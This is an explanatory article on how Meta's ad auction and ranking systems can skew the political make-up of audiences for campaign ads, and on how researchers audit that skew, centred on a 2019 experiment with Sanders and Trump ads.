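# Measuring skewed delivery of political and climate ads on social media

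## How an ad is matched to the people who see it

Political parties, candidates, companies and campaign groups buy ads on Meta's social networks, Facebook and Instagram, to win votes, raise money or shift opinion on issues such as climate policy. The buyer describes the audience it wants. The budget often runs out before everyone in that audience has seen the ad, so Meta's software chooses who sees it and sets the price of each showing. Since 2019, researchers have bought test ads and searched public archives to find out whether those choices depend on the ad's content. For example, an ad for a left-wing party might go mostly to people on the left even when the party asked for everyone. Such an imbalance is usually called delivery skew.

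The practical worry is that a campaign trying to persuade its opponents' voters may have to pay more to reach them than to reach its own, and that those voters cannot know which ads they weren't shown. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, ran what they believed was the first test of this for political ads. They divide the process into two phases. In the first, ad targeting, the advertiser makes the ad and chooses who may be shown it. Then, in ad delivery, the platform chooses which of those people see it. Most of the public argument about "microtargeting" has concerned the advertiser's choice.

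### What the advertiser decides

A group campaigning for a clean-energy ballot measure in one American state might want voters of both parties to see its video. It starts with the creative, the industry's term for an ad's images, video, text and link. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* policy covers ballot initiatives and requires the group to complete an authorisation process. The group must also declare the campaign as political when setting it up.

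The declaration does not narrow its choice of audience. Under Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, developer documentation updated in May 2026, advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products in the United States may not pick a gender or a postcode, but the label leaves the audience options for political ads alone. (In the European Union the group could not run the ad at all. Meta stopped carrying political and social-issue ads there on October 6, 2025, in response to a new EU regulation.)

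The group can target the ad by location, age range and interests that Meta has inferred from people's behaviour. It can also upload a list of names, email addresses or phone numbers, perhaps from the state's voter file, which Meta matches to accounts to create a custom audience. When Ali and colleagues ran their ads in 2019, advertisers could also select people by Meta's guess at their politics, using labels such as "Likely engagement with US political content (Conservative)".

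The group next chooses an objective, the result it asks Meta to pursue. Ali and colleagues expected political advertisers to favour two objectives, reach (showing the ad to as many different people as possible) and traffic (finding the people most likely to click). According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, updated in June 2026, each objective carries an optimisation goal, which the system uses to decide who sees the ad.

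Last, the group sets a budget, by the day or for the whole campaign. It may also state a bid, the most it will pay for a result. In a guide for advertisers, Facebook (2017) described a "lowest cost" option under which Facebook sets the bid and tries to get the most results for the money. Ali and colleagues thought it natural for advertisers to leave the bidding to the platform, since advertisers don't know enough about the auction to bid well.

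### What the platform decides

Meta then reviews the ad. Most of the ads that Ali and colleagues submitted were approved within 30 minutes, some took hours, and a few were never approved.

After that, nothing happens until somebody in the target audience opens the app. At that moment Meta runs an auction among the ads whose advertisers want that person. Instagram, on a help page for users, lists three things that make up an ad's "total value score": the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate and the quality of the ad. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, based on activity both on and off Meta's apps. Facebook's 2017 guide gave the arithmetic:

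total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality

The last term, which the guide called "user value", covered, among other things, predicted and actual reactions to the ad, what people found after clicking, and how often they had already seen it. The ad with the highest total wins the slot. Instagram adds that Meta may make adjustments that affect outcomes and prices, so the formula is best read as an outline.

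Suppose the user leans left. The clean-energy group and a group opposing the measure each bid $5 for a click. Meta's model predicts a 1% chance that this user clicks on the first ad and a 0.6% chance for the second, so the first bid is worth 5 cents for this showing and the second is worth 3 cents. With equal quality scores, the clean-energy ad wins. The opposing group would have to bid about $8.33 to tie (0.6% of $8.33 is 5 cents), or have a quality score worth 2 cents more.

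Facebook's 2019 documentation, quoted by Ali and colleagues, told advertisers that "we subsidize relevant ads in auctions, so more relevant ads often cost less". Facebook does this by counting the predicted response towards the strength of the bid, and no money goes to the advertiser. For campaigns that pay by the click, "subsidize" is arguably an overstatement, because an ad with a 1% chance of earning $5 is worth more to the platform than one with a 0.6% chance. The word fits the quality term better, since that term adds value that nobody has bid. Either way, advertisers pay less to reach people whom Meta expects to respond and more to reach everyone else.

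The same sum also determines the price. Facebook's guide stated that a winner pays only the value it displaced from the losers. The clean-energy group would then pay about 3 cents for this user, or $30 per thousand showings at that rate. If its opponent had bid enough to win, it would have paid about 5 cents, or $50 per thousand. The plaintiff in *Iron Tribe Fitness v. Meta Platforms, Inc* alleges that Facebook instead charged a blend of the highest and second-highest bids. That would raise both prices without removing the gap between them. Ali and colleagues measured a gap of this kind with real campaign ads.

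The example assumes that both groups want clicks. If they choose reach instead, they want the ad to be shown, and judging by the formula alone, a user's politics should barely affect the first term. The quality term could still vary between users because it depends partly on predicted reactions. Choosing reach may therefore weaken the mechanism, but the published rule doesn't guarantee that this choice eliminates it.

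### How single auctions add up to a skewed audience

Differences in predicted click rate can skew an ad's audience over thousands of auctions. Suppose the clean-energy group targets 8,000 people, half left-leaning with a predicted click rate of 1% and half right-leaning with a rate of 0.6%. Each person opens the app once, which triggers one auction. The best competing ad's value is spread evenly between 2 and 10 cents, and all the ads are of equal quality. The group's ad is worth 5 cents in auctions for left-leaning people, so it wins three in eight and reaches 1,500 of them. It is worth 3 cents in auctions for right-leaning people, so it wins one in eight and reaches 500. The resulting audience is 75% left-leaning, although the group targeted both sides equally and nobody at Meta wrote a rule about parties.

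A smaller budget can increase the skew. According to Facebook's guide, the system may "discount" a bid to make the money last, collecting the cheapest results first. If the group's bid is halved to $2.50, its ad is worth 2.5 cents for left-leaning users and 1.5 cents for right-leaning users. It now wins 250 auctions among left-leaning users and none among right-leaning users. These numbers are invented, and the real spread of competing bids is not public, but the direction agrees with Ali and colleagues' report that skew was most acute for small budgets.

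Instagram says its models estimate the action rate better as more people view an ad, click on it or give feedback. So if right-leaning users click on an ad more than the model expected, their predicted rate should rise. But the model can learn how much the ad appeals to them only if some of them see it, and there is little evidence to learn from if the ad keeps losing the auctions to reach them. Facebook's guide advised advertisers seeking purchases or similar actions to aim for at least 50 results a week, which a small local campaign may never reach.

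Delivery skew is the difference between the make-up of the people shown an ad and a baseline, which must be stated because different baselines give different results. The clean-energy ad above was targeted at an audience that was 50% left-leaning, but 75% of the people shown it were left-leaning, a skew of 25 percentage points against the targeted audience. Suppose left-leaning people in this state open Instagram more often, so that 60% of the people shown a neutral reminder to vote, bought at the same time for the same audience, are also left-leaning. Against that comparison ad, the skew is 15 points. The first figure measures how far the group fell short of the audience it wanted. The second is closer to the effect of the ad's content, because app use and competition from other advertisers affect both ads alike.

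Researchers first demonstrated this kind of skew in 2019, for job and housing ads. Summing up that work, Ali and colleagues wrote that ads aimed at the same audience could reach viewers who were over 95% women or under 15% women, depending only on the ads' content.

Meta does not dispute that its system sends different ads to different people. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, call this divergent delivery and describe it as intentional. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time. They examined 181,890 A/B tests, in which advertisers run two or more versions of a campaign on randomly separated groups of users. For each test, they compared the versions' audiences on dozens of characteristics, and 22% of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a notable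 difference. This is a lot of sorting, but the figure doesn't isolate the effect of content, because the versions could also differ in objective, budget or targeting.

### Ranking and automated campaigns in 2026

The formula has changed little in outline since 2017, but the systems that supply its predictions are largely new. Meta (2024) described a first stage, Andromeda, that narrows tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand for each person before larger models rank them. An ad that Andromeda drops for a user never reaches the final ranking, so skew can begin before Meta compares total values.

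The ranking relies on GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model. Meta trained it on the content of ads and on people's behaviour towards both ads and ordinary posts, and what GEM has learned is transferred to hundreds of smaller models that serve particular parts of the apps (Meta, 2025). GEM was still the foundation model for ad recommendations on both networks in August 2026, according to Meta (2026). According to a companion post (Meta, 2026), user histories run to thousands of clicks, views and purchases, and features drawn from an ad's content help most when the ad is new and has little record of responses. The system can therefore estimate who will like a political ad before anyone has seen it.

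Meta's engineers report their progress in clicks and purchases. Meta (2026), for instance, credits a ranking model introduced on Instagram in late 2025 with 5% more click-throughs among targeted users. These figures don't measure whether political skew has grown. More accurate predictions could widen the gap between the rates estimated for left-leaning and right-leaning users, or narrow it where the older models' estimates were crude. Either way, Meta has since rebuilt the system that the 2019 experiments measured.

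Automation has also replaced choices that advertisers used to make, mainly through Advantage+, a suite of automated settings. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes the suite in detail. In the table, an "ad set" is a group of ads that share an audience.

| Choice | Set by hand | Under Advantage+ |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see the ad | Age, gender, interests and lists act as limits | Most entries become suggestions; location and minimum age still bind |
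| Where it appears | The advertiser picks, for example, the Facebook feed only | Any eligible spot on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Threads or partner apps |
| How the money is divided | A fixed sum for each ad set | One sum for the campaign, which the system divides |
| What the ad looks like | The advertiser's own creative | Meta's tools can generate or change it |

The row about money may matter most for skew. A group that wanted to reach both parties equally could make one ad set for Democrats and another for Republicans and give each half the budget. If it sets a single budget for both, the system can move money towards whichever ad set gets cheaper results. Burtch and colleagues also single out automatic placement as a clear way for delivery to diverge, because Facebook and Instagram have different users and the system may show one ad mainly on Facebook and another mainly on Instagram.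 Rijo records that Meta also removed a manual control in January 2025, the option to exclude people by detailed characteristics such as interests.

It is not entirely clear how far this applies to political ads. By late 2025 Meta had made Advantage+ part of the standard set-up for new campaigns, according to The Keyword's *Meta integrates Advantage+ into default ad campaigns* (2025). Only campaigns seeking sales, app installations or leads (contact details of interested people) can be fully automated, though campaigns for reach or traffic can still use individual automated settings. In *Special Ad Categories and Algorithmic Targeting*, a post for ad buyers, Jon Loomer found that the automated audience was switched on by default after selecting a special category. Meta's documentation for a related feature still listed political ads as ineligible, so political advertisers would do well to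 check the setting itself.

*Meta offers creative targeting for ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta added a feature that lets outside ad-buying platforms set different ages and genders for different parts of a campaign. But in the same month, the bookseller Bookshop.org discovered that Meta's software had added an illustration to one of its ads without its knowledge. Rijo (2026) describes the case in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, along with new contract terms that reportedly make advertisers solely responsible for such edits. Although the Bookshop.org ad was not political, the creative is one of the inputs to the estimated action rate, so a changed picture can change who sees an ad. An advertiser who missed the edit would have no reason to connect it to a change in audience.

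## How outsiders measure the political make-up of an ad's audience

Advertisers can't tell from Meta's reports whether a political ad reached both sides. The reports give impressions (showings of the ad), reach (the number of different people who saw it), clicks and spending. Meta breaks these figures down by age, gender and region, but not by politics. Ali and colleagues already lacked a political breakdown in 2019. Outside researchers get the same totals as any other advertiser, but no list of who saw the ad.

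Outsiders have found two ways to measure the political make-up of an ad's audience. They can build the target audience so that a person's region indicates their party, or they can buy the same ad twice, targeting liberals with one copy and conservatives with the other.

### Using region as a code for party

The regional method began as a way to measure race. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), an earlier paper by largely the same team, drew on North Carolina's public voter records, which give each voter's name, address and race. The records also show party registration, so Ali and colleagues could adapt the method to politics. Their regions were media markets, groups of counties that the ratings company Nielsen originally drew up to mark where people receive similar local television. The procedure has six steps:

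1. Split the state's media markets into two sets with roughly equal populations.
2. List registered Democrats from one set and registered Republicans from the other.
3. Upload both lists and compare Facebook's "Estimated Daily Reach" for each. Ali and colleagues entered a huge budget, such as $1 million a day, so that the figure approximated the number of listed people who use Facebook on a given day.
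4. Shorten the list with the higher estimate and upload it again, until the two estimates match.
5. Run the ad to both lists as one audience and ask Facebook for reach by market. Everyone reached in the Democrats' markets counts as a Democrat, and everyone reached in the Republicans' markets counts as a Republican.
6. Repeat with an audience in which the parties have swapped regions.

Ali and colleagues built four audiences this way, two for each arrangement.

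| Audience | Greensboro and Charlotte | Wilmington, Raleigh–Durham and two Greenville markets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70,000 Democrats | 63,137 Republicans |
| B | 70,000 Republicans | 70,000 Democrats |
| C | 70,000 Democrats | 54,000 Republicans |
| D | 70,000 Republicans | 64,166 Democrats |

The uneven numbers come from step 4. In audience C, 54,000 Republicans had the same estimated daily reach as 70,000 Democrats. In audience A, which has the same arrangement, it took 63,137 Republicans to match the Democrats' estimated reach. Samples this large should hardly differ by chance, so Facebook's estimates are probably coarse.

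Swapping which party comes from which region cancels out the effect of local tastes. Suppose Facebook shows an ad to people around Charlotte 1.5 times as often as to people around Raleigh because people around Charlotte like it more, whatever their party. In audience A, where the Charlotte people are Democrats and the Raleigh people are Republicans, the ad appears to reach 60% Democrats. In audience B, where the parties are swapped, it appears to reach 40%. Combining the results from both audiences gives 50%, which is correct because party had no effect on who saw the ad.

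A comparison ad, such as the neutral reminder to vote that Ali and colleagues ran alongside their partisan ads, controls for differences in app use and competition, but not for a local preference for one particular ad. *Discrimination through optimization* gives the example that people in Wilmington might want cheap houses and people in Charlotte luxury rentals, regardless of race. In a single audience, that difference would look like racial skew. A careful test therefore needs both a comparison ad and a second audience with the groups' locations swapped.

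Even together, these measurements don't separate party from traits correlated with it in both regions. Black voters in North Carolina mostly register as Democrats, so an algorithm that sorted people by race, age or taste in music could produce a party skew without estimating anyone's politics. The reason for the skew may not matter much to a campaign that wants to reach Republicans, but it matters more for claims about how Meta's system works.

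The regions do not have to be in the same state. Ali and colleagues tested ads on campaign donors, whose names they took from federal filings and the Democratic fundraising platform ActBlue. They randomly split all 210 American media markets into two sets. They had enough names for only two audiences, each with 32,000 Democratic donors and about 41,000 Republican ones.

Anyone repeating the work now has to use different market areas. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a notice to developers, announced that from June 22, 2026 the company would stop reporting results by Nielsen market and use areas defined by another measurement company, Comscore. NinjaCat's *Meta Ads* (2026), a product update from a maker of reporting software, confirms that the old breakdown no longer returns data. Adapting the method looks manageable. According to Social Media Today, both systems have 210 areas based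 on local television markets, and Meta's *Transitioning to Comscore Markets for Automotive Model Ads* (2026) gives car advertisers a table for converting the old codes. An auditor would still have to check the borders, because a voter whose county has moved into the other party's set of areas would be counted for the wrong party.

### Buying the same ad for two audiences

The paired method doesn't depend on regional reporting. Ali and colleagues ran two copies of an ad at the same time and with equal budgets, one to people whom Facebook had labelled as likely to engage with liberal political content and the other to people with the matching conservative label. Each copy has its own report, so the researchers could see the reach and price for each side. The liberal share of the audience is the liberal copy's reach divided by the combined reach of both copies.

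To get audiences of similar size, the researchers drew a circle around a town and changed its radius until the daily estimates roughly matched. Around Richlands, Virginia, they needed a radius of 34 miles to find 5,000 liberals but only 10 miles to find 5,000 conservatives. The two groups live partly in different places, and this design does not swap locations between the groups to correct for that. Comparing two ads on the same pair of audiences removes most of the problem, unless one ad has a special local appeal. In some tests, they also limited the audiences to users with an inferred interest in Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump, which left about 1,500 liberals and 1,400 conservatives around Celina, Ohio.

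A region-coded ad has a single budget, and the platform can spend more of it on one party than the other. In the paired design each side has its own budget, so skew shows up as a difference in price. If 1,000 people cost $10 on the liberal side and $15 on the conservative side, equal budgets buy three liberals for every two conservatives, and the audience is 60% liberal. Ali and colleagues also optimised for clicks in the region-coded tests and for reach in the paired ones, so a figure of 60% from one design is not comparable with 60% from the other. The paired design more closely matches the situation of a campaign that sets money aside for its opponents' voters and wants to know how many of them it will reach.

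It is doubtful whether Facebook's political labels still exist. Meta announced in *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* (Chen, 2021) that it would remove sensitive targeting options, citing people's evolving expectations of how advertisers may reach them. The Markup reported in *Facebook Says It's Dropped "Sensitive" Ad Targeting Categories* (2022) that political causes were among the affected categories, but that the company had not specified exactly which options would go. An auditor would have to check the ad-buying tool to see whether the labels remain. If they are gone, the auditor could keep the paired design by uploading Democrats and Republicans from a voter file as separate lists, which would also replace Facebook's guess about each person's politics with their actual party registration.

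### Testing the difference between two ads

Both methods produce a share, such as the percentage of Democrats among the people an ad reached. Ali and colleagues put a 99% confidence interval around each share. If p is the observed share, n is the number of people reached and z is 2.576, the limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a large audience this is almost the same as the textbook p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), but the limits can't stray below 0% or above 100%. If the intervals for two ads don't overlap, the difference is statistically significant. If they do overlap, it may or may not be, and the researchers turn to a two-proportion z-test:

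Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the share of Democrats in the two audiences combined, and a Z above 2.576 is significant at the 99% level.

As an example, suppose two ads each reach 5,000 people, and Democrats make up 69% of one audience and 39% of the other, roughly the shares Ali and colleagues found for a Sanders ad and a Trump ad. The intervals are far apart, running from 67.3% to 70.7% and from 37.2% to 40.8%. The combined share is 54%, so the denominator of Z is √(0.54 × 0.46 × 2/5,000), or about 0.01. Dividing the gap of 0.30 by 0.01 gives a Z of about 30.

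### Counting ads as well as people

The formula treats the 5,000 people as independent, like separate coin tosses, and a Z of 30 would all but rule out chance if they were. But Meta's system applies the same model of an ad to everybody, and a few early clicks from Democrats may tilt all the showings that follow. Other advertisers' bids can also push many showings in the same direction. Two identical ads could therefore reach audiences that differ by much more than the formula predicts. The test is good evidence that these two runs reached different audiences, but weaker evidence that another two runs would.

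If the Democratic share varies between identical copies of an ad with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between a single Sanders run and a single Trump run has a standard error of about 7 points. A 30-point gap is then about 4 standard errors rather than 30. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the gap is only about 2 standard errors, below the 2.576 threshold. Reaching 50,000 people with each ad would barely help, because a larger audience reduces only the coin-toss error.

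Running four copies of each ad would help. If the copies still varied by 10 points, the standard error would fall to about 7 points, and the gap would again be about 4 standard errors. The threshold would rise to about 3.7 standard errors, because eight ads give only a rough estimate of how much copies vary.

Ali and colleagues ran four copies of each ad, one for each audience in the table. But they added up the reach before testing, as *Discrimination through optimization* had done, so their Z doesn't reflect how much the copies differed. A more cautious analysis would calculate the gap between the Sanders and Trump ads within each audience and test those four gaps. Their direction alone would be weak evidence, because if content made no difference, the Sanders ad's reach would still be more Democratic in all four audiences one time in 16. Four gaps of similar size, each near 30 points,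 would be much harder to attribute to chance, as would agreement across separate experiments. All eight of the paired comparisons leaned the expected way, which would happen about once in 256 tries if each were independent and equally likely to lean either way.

Running extra copies of the same Sanders ad helps account for chance differences between runs, but it doesn't show that other Sanders ads would be delivered the same way. In *Discrimination through optimization*, the image was the main factor steering bodybuilding ads to men and cosmetics ads to women, so a political result might depend on one photograph. To draw conclusions about partisan ads in general, a researcher needs to test several different ads for each side.

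### Missing and mislabelled people

Some people on an uploaded list never enter the audience, because Facebook can't match their details to an account. *Discrimination through optimization* reports that when lists of a million random phone numbers were uploaded, Facebook matched about 220,000 users per list. The match rate may be higher for voter records, but Facebook stopped publishing match counts after researchers showed that the counts could leak private information. The substitute is Facebook's Estimated Daily Reach, which gives only an estimate.

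If Republicans match less often than Democrats and the estimates don't account for this, a supposedly even audience might be 60% Democratic. That would make 50% the wrong baseline, but it would distort a comparison between ads much less. In the example above, the same preferences applied to a 60–40 audience would give about 77% and 49% instead of 69% and 39%, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 28.

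Some people also see the ad somewhere other than where their voter record places them. In *Discrimination through optimization*, about 10% of the delivery fell outside the coded markets, perhaps because voters were travelling, had moved or had out-of-date records. Researchers can leave these people out, but they can't detect a voter who has moved from Charlotte to Raleigh and so counts for the wrong party. If 3% of each party were in the other party's region, a true share of 69% would be measured as 68%. Such errors pull shares towards 50% and so hide some of the skew.

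This distortion is much greater when auditors have to guess people's groups. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, calculated its effect on tests that compare two ads. They studied race, which they inferred from names and addresses, but the same algebra would apply to inferred party. They tested the inference method on 100,000 North Carolina voters, using the 50% probability cut-off from Meta's own fairness system. Of the people it classed as Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it classed as white, 14% were Black.

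In Imana and colleagues' model, a neutral ad reaches a fraction R of everyone in the audience. A skewed ad reaches R × S of the disadvantaged group and R × (2 − S) of the other. If S is 0.8 and the labels are correct, the skewed ad's audience is 40% Black, against 50% for the neutral ad, a skew of 10 points. With the North Carolina error rates, about half of the people labeled Black belong to the other group and get the ad at the higher rate, so the measured skew shrinks to 3.3 points. At about 650 impressions per ad, Z drops from 3.6 to 1.2. That is below even the 1.64 that Imana and colleagues require, so an auditor would miss a real skew. They prove that, under the model's assumptions, inference errors shrink a measured skew but never create one.

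They also propose a correction in which the auditor takes the error rates from a place with good records and combines them with the ad's reported delivery to each inferred group. This gives two equations for the two unknowns, R and S. The auditor solves them to estimate the true counts, then uses those estimates in the z-test. In simulations with 10,000 people targeted, the corrected test detected the skews with S between roughly 0.74 and 0.92 that the uncorrected test missed.

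The corrected figure is clearly a better estimate of the size of the skew. The gain in significance is less convincing, because scaling 3.3 points back up to 10 also triples the random noise, yet the z-test treats the corrected counts as observed data. Some of the extra detections would therefore come with extra false alarms. Imana and colleagues modelled only the expected error and left its variance to future work. Until someone models the variance, a larger sample or a stricter cut-off is safer. Raising the cut-off to 70% reduced the share of white people in the supposedly Black group from 47% to 38%, though it also left fewer people to target.

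The proof assumes that the algorithm responds to people's true attributes. That assumption probably fails for Facebook's own political labels, because the labels and the delivery predictions both draw on people's behaviour. A registered Republican who clicks on liberal posts may be labelled liberal and also be shown liberal ads. Delivery would then look more skewed when measured by label than by party registration. Outsiders also can't easily check the labels. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) note in *Into the Unknown* that ad platforms publish no accuracy figures for the demographic labels they infer, and that outside checks disagree.

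Some people in an ad's audience have no label. Corpus and Koenecke studied Google ads for a state government's small-business website, where Google classes users as male, female or unknown. The leading audit methods leave out the unknowns, who aren't a random sample, because people who leave few traces online tend to be poorer. Meta may have fewer such gaps because more of its users are logged in, but the gap could still be wide for politics. A label for likely engagement with political content leaves out people who ignore politics, and an audience of registered Democrats and Republicans leaves out everyone who belongs to neither party. Many of the undecided voters a campaign most wants to persuade are probably in those groups, and neither method can measure whether they saw the ad.

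## The controlled experiment on American campaign ads

Ali and colleagues used both methods in 2019. The team, from Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and the non-profit Upturn, registered as political advertisers and spent over $13,000 on Facebook ads. They released a draft in December 2019 and published the finished paper in March 2021.

The ads promoted Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump, who had each spent more on Facebook than any other major candidate in his party. The researchers reasoned that a few thousand dollars of extra advertising was least likely to affect the candidates who spent the most. They copied most of the ads from the Ad Library, Meta's public archive, and reworded them so that the candidate no longer spoke in the first person.

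### Voter lists and donor lists

The first test used the four lists of North Carolina voters, with region as a proxy for party. A Sanders ad, a Trump ad and a neutral reminder to vote ran for each list at the same time, from the same account and with a budget of $20 a day per ad. Democrats made up about 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad and about 39% of those who saw the Trump ad, and Republicans made up the rest.

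The neutral ad's audience was 47% Democratic, a figure that Ali and colleagues gave only in the draft. Against that baseline, the Sanders ad's audience skewed 22 points towards Democrats and the Trump ad's skewed 8 points towards Republicans. It isn't clear why the skew was larger for the Sanders ad. Each candidate had only one ad in this test, so the cause may be a particular picture or phrase.

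These ads ran with the traffic objective, so Facebook looked for people likely to click. Democrats presumably click on Sanders ads more often than Republicans, and a campaign that wants donations or volunteers might be pleased with an audience that is 69% Democratic. The test is good evidence that changing the ad alone changes the politics of the audience, but a campaign might avoid the skew by choosing an objective other than traffic.

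The team then ran the same three ads to lists of campaign donors, to see whether the skew would be even stronger among people who had recently engaged with politics. They found no statistically significant skew. They guess that Facebook didn't have enough information about these people to estimate which ads were relevant to them. That would be odd, since donors should leave more evidence of their politics online than the average registered voter. The donor test had half as many ads, but the smaller sample is unlikely to have hidden a 30-point gap, so the result looks like a real exception that remains unexplained.

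### Asking for reach instead of clicks

For the paired tests, Ali and colleagues chose the reach objective and paid for impressions, so Facebook had no direct financial reason to look for people who would click. Each test ran a Sanders ad and a Trump ad for a few hours, targeting each ad to one liberal and one conservative audience. The team ran these tests in eight places, using ads about issues and ads for campaign merchandise. Every time, the Sanders ad reached a significantly more liberal audience than the Trump ad.

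According to the draft's summary, liberals made up over 60% of the people who saw the Sanders ads and 25% of those who saw the Trump ads. *Facebook has already decided how you're going to vote*, a news article from the lead researchers' university, Northeastern, misreported this as 60% of liberal users seeing the Democratic ads and 25% seeing the Republican ones. The percentages are shares of each ad's audience, not of all liberal users.

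Choosing reach therefore doesn't remove the skew, which presumably comes from the auction's quality term or one of the adjustments Meta doesn't describe.

The skews tended to be smaller when the audience had more than 10,000 daily users. Ali and colleagues suspect that a large audience contains enough people on both sides who would find the ad relevant. In a small audience, Facebook may soon run out of such people on the opposing side, and then raise the price of reaching that side or pause delivery to it. They call skew "a pervasive property of Facebook's ad delivery system". That description fits the results for the eight places but not those for the donors.

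### The price of reaching the other side

In August 2019 the team ran a longer test of what happens when a campaign targets people who probably disagree with it. According to the draft, the audiences were about 34,000 liberals in Michigan and 38,000 conservatives in Michigan and Wisconsin. Each ad had a budget of $100 a day for each audience, and the team told Facebook to show it to each person at most once a week. They expected to reach almost everyone within seven days. The table gives the results for conservatives. The neutral ad's figures again come from the draft.

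| Ad | Price per 1,000 impressions, day one | People reached, day one | People reached, seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | $10.98 | 7,588 | 21,792 |
| Neutral | $12.65 | 6,584 | about 23,000 |
| Sanders | $15.39 | 4,772 | 17,964 |

On the first day, the Sanders ad cost 40% more to show to conservatives than the Trump ad and reached 37% fewer of them. Compared with the neutral ad, the Sanders ad cost 22% more and the Trump ad 13% less, so the gap combined a penalty for the non-aligned ad with a discount for the aligned one. Price doesn't explain the whole difference in reach, because Facebook also spent less on the Sanders ad that day (about $73, compared with about $83 on the Trump ad, if each person saw the ad only once). Among liberals, the pattern reversed and the Trump ad cost more.

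Over the full week, the Sanders ad reached 17,964 conservatives and the Trump ad 21,792. The paper puts the shortfall for non-aligned ads at "over 20%", but these figures give 17.6%. The Trump ad reached 21% more people than the Sanders ad, which may explain the discrepancy. The gap probably narrowed during the week because the budget was large enough for the ads to reach much of the audience. A campaign with less money for the same audience might see a gap closer to that of the first day.

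Ali and colleagues also report that a campaign with a non-aligned ad paid 2 to 3.5 times as much as its competitor to reach the same audience. This seems at first inconsistent with the other figures, because if both ads spent their full $700, the Sanders ad cost about $39 per thousand conservatives reached and the Trump ad about $32, a difference of only 21%.

The ratios differ because the higher one compares the ads when each had reached the same number of people, and prices rose steeply as an ad reached more of its audience. For the Sanders ad, the draft says the first 1,000 liberals cost about $5 to reach and the first 1,000 conservatives about $10. Once the ad had reached 10,000 people in each audience, the next 1,000 cost about $15 for liberals and $37 for conservatives. The Trump ad reached the cheaper conservatives sooner, and the rest of its budget went to more expensive ones, which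 raised its average cost.

On these numbers, a campaign that sets aside a fixed sum for its opponents' supporters would reach nearly a fifth fewer of them in a week than its rival would. If it instead had to reach a fixed number of them, it would pay at least double.

By the end of the week, reaching a thousand liberals cost $21 with the Sanders ad and over $40 with the Trump ad. These figures aren't quite comparable, because delivery of the Sanders ad slowed after the second day and more than $250 of its budget went unspent, so it had fewer of the expensive late showings.

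In the draft, the Sanders ad cost about twice as much among conservatives even for the first thousand people, when Facebook still had more than 30,000 others to choose from. This is also evidence against the idea that Facebook charges more only after it runs out of receptive people on the opposing side.

### The same ad with different pages behind it

Ali and colleagues designed a test in which users' reactions couldn't skew who saw the ads. Otherwise, conservatives might scroll past a Sanders ad or hide it, and Facebook might respond by raising the price of showing it to other conservatives.

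The researchers made a plain ad with an American flag and a call to register to vote, which linked to a website they controlled. When an advertiser submits an ad, Facebook's crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, visits the link. The researchers' server recognised requests from Facebook's internet addresses and returned a copy of Sanders's campaign page for one version of the ad and a copy of Trump's for the other. Anyone else who followed the link was sent to a government page about registering to vote. Users therefore saw the same ad and landing page for both versions, while Facebook's system received a different campaign page for each.

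Both versions ran for two days, with the reach objective, to about 3,000 liberals and 3,600 conservatives in the same city. The version with Sanders's page reached a more liberal audience than the version with Trump's page. Reaching the first 1,000 conservatives cost 1.4 times as much with Sanders's page as with Trump's. For liberals, the version with Trump's page cost 1.4 times as much.

If users' reactions were the only cause of skew, both versions should have reached the same mix of people at the same price, because people have no reason to react differently to identical ads. Apart from chance, the remaining explanation is that Facebook's system treated the ads differently because of the linked page. Users' behaviour probably still matters indirectly, since Facebook's models may well have learned from earlier users that liberals respond better to Sanders material. But that is a prediction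 based on content, and nothing people did in this test had confirmed it.

Chance is harder to rule out here than in the voter-list test. On the published chart, liberals make up roughly 40% to 50% of both audiences, so the gap was much smaller than 30 points, and each version ran only once per audience. The draft describes a second pair of audiences around Scranton, Pennsylvania, and reports skewed delivery for the experiment as a whole, which makes chance a slightly less likely explanation. Running several more copies of each version would have been a better check. The versions differed only in the page they linked to, so the test leaves out the effect of anything Facebook infers from an ad's picture and text.

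Reactions may still add to the skew. In the week-long test, ads with a higher share of "like" and "love" reactions had lower prices, with a correlation of −0.91. But this correlation is based on about six ads and doesn't show which came first. People may have made an ad cheaper by liking it, or Facebook may have sent the cheaper ads to people already inclined to like them.

Free exposure through sharing doesn't seem to explain the prices. According to the draft, 0.34% of conservatives shared the non-aligned ad and 0.03% shared the neutral ad, yet the neutral ad reached more people at a lower price. This result also fits poorly with the simple explanation that Facebook rewards whichever ads get the most engagement.

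### Checks and limits

The Sanders and Trump ads ran at the same time and could have been bidding against each other, so the team re-ran some of them separately and found similar skews. The team also got similar results using a second advertising account linked to an unrelated Facebook page.

For the draft, the researchers also varied the total budget from $10 to $100 per campaign, with a maximum bid of $10 in each auction. The skews were again similar. These are tiny sums for a presidential campaign, but the draft cites earlier research finding that 82% of political ads on Facebook cost less than $100.

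The experiment covered only two candidates, who were far apart politically. It might be harder for Facebook to sort the audiences for two moderates or two primary rivals, and Ali and colleagues make no strong claims about candidates from the same party. The researchers' accounts also had little history. A real campaign has years of clicks and donations for the system to learn from, which could make the skew larger or smaller. The results don't extend to other platforms, which may use different auctions and predictions.

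A ratio of 2:1 or 3.5:1 is also a poor guide to what a campaign would pay now, because the prices were measured in 2019, before Meta rebuilt its ranking system. Some of the audiences could not be recreated in the same way either. They relied on inferred interests such as "Donald Trump for President", and Chen listed political figures among the targeting options that Meta would remove. Existing campaigns could mostly keep using those options until March 17, 2022.

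### Facebook's response

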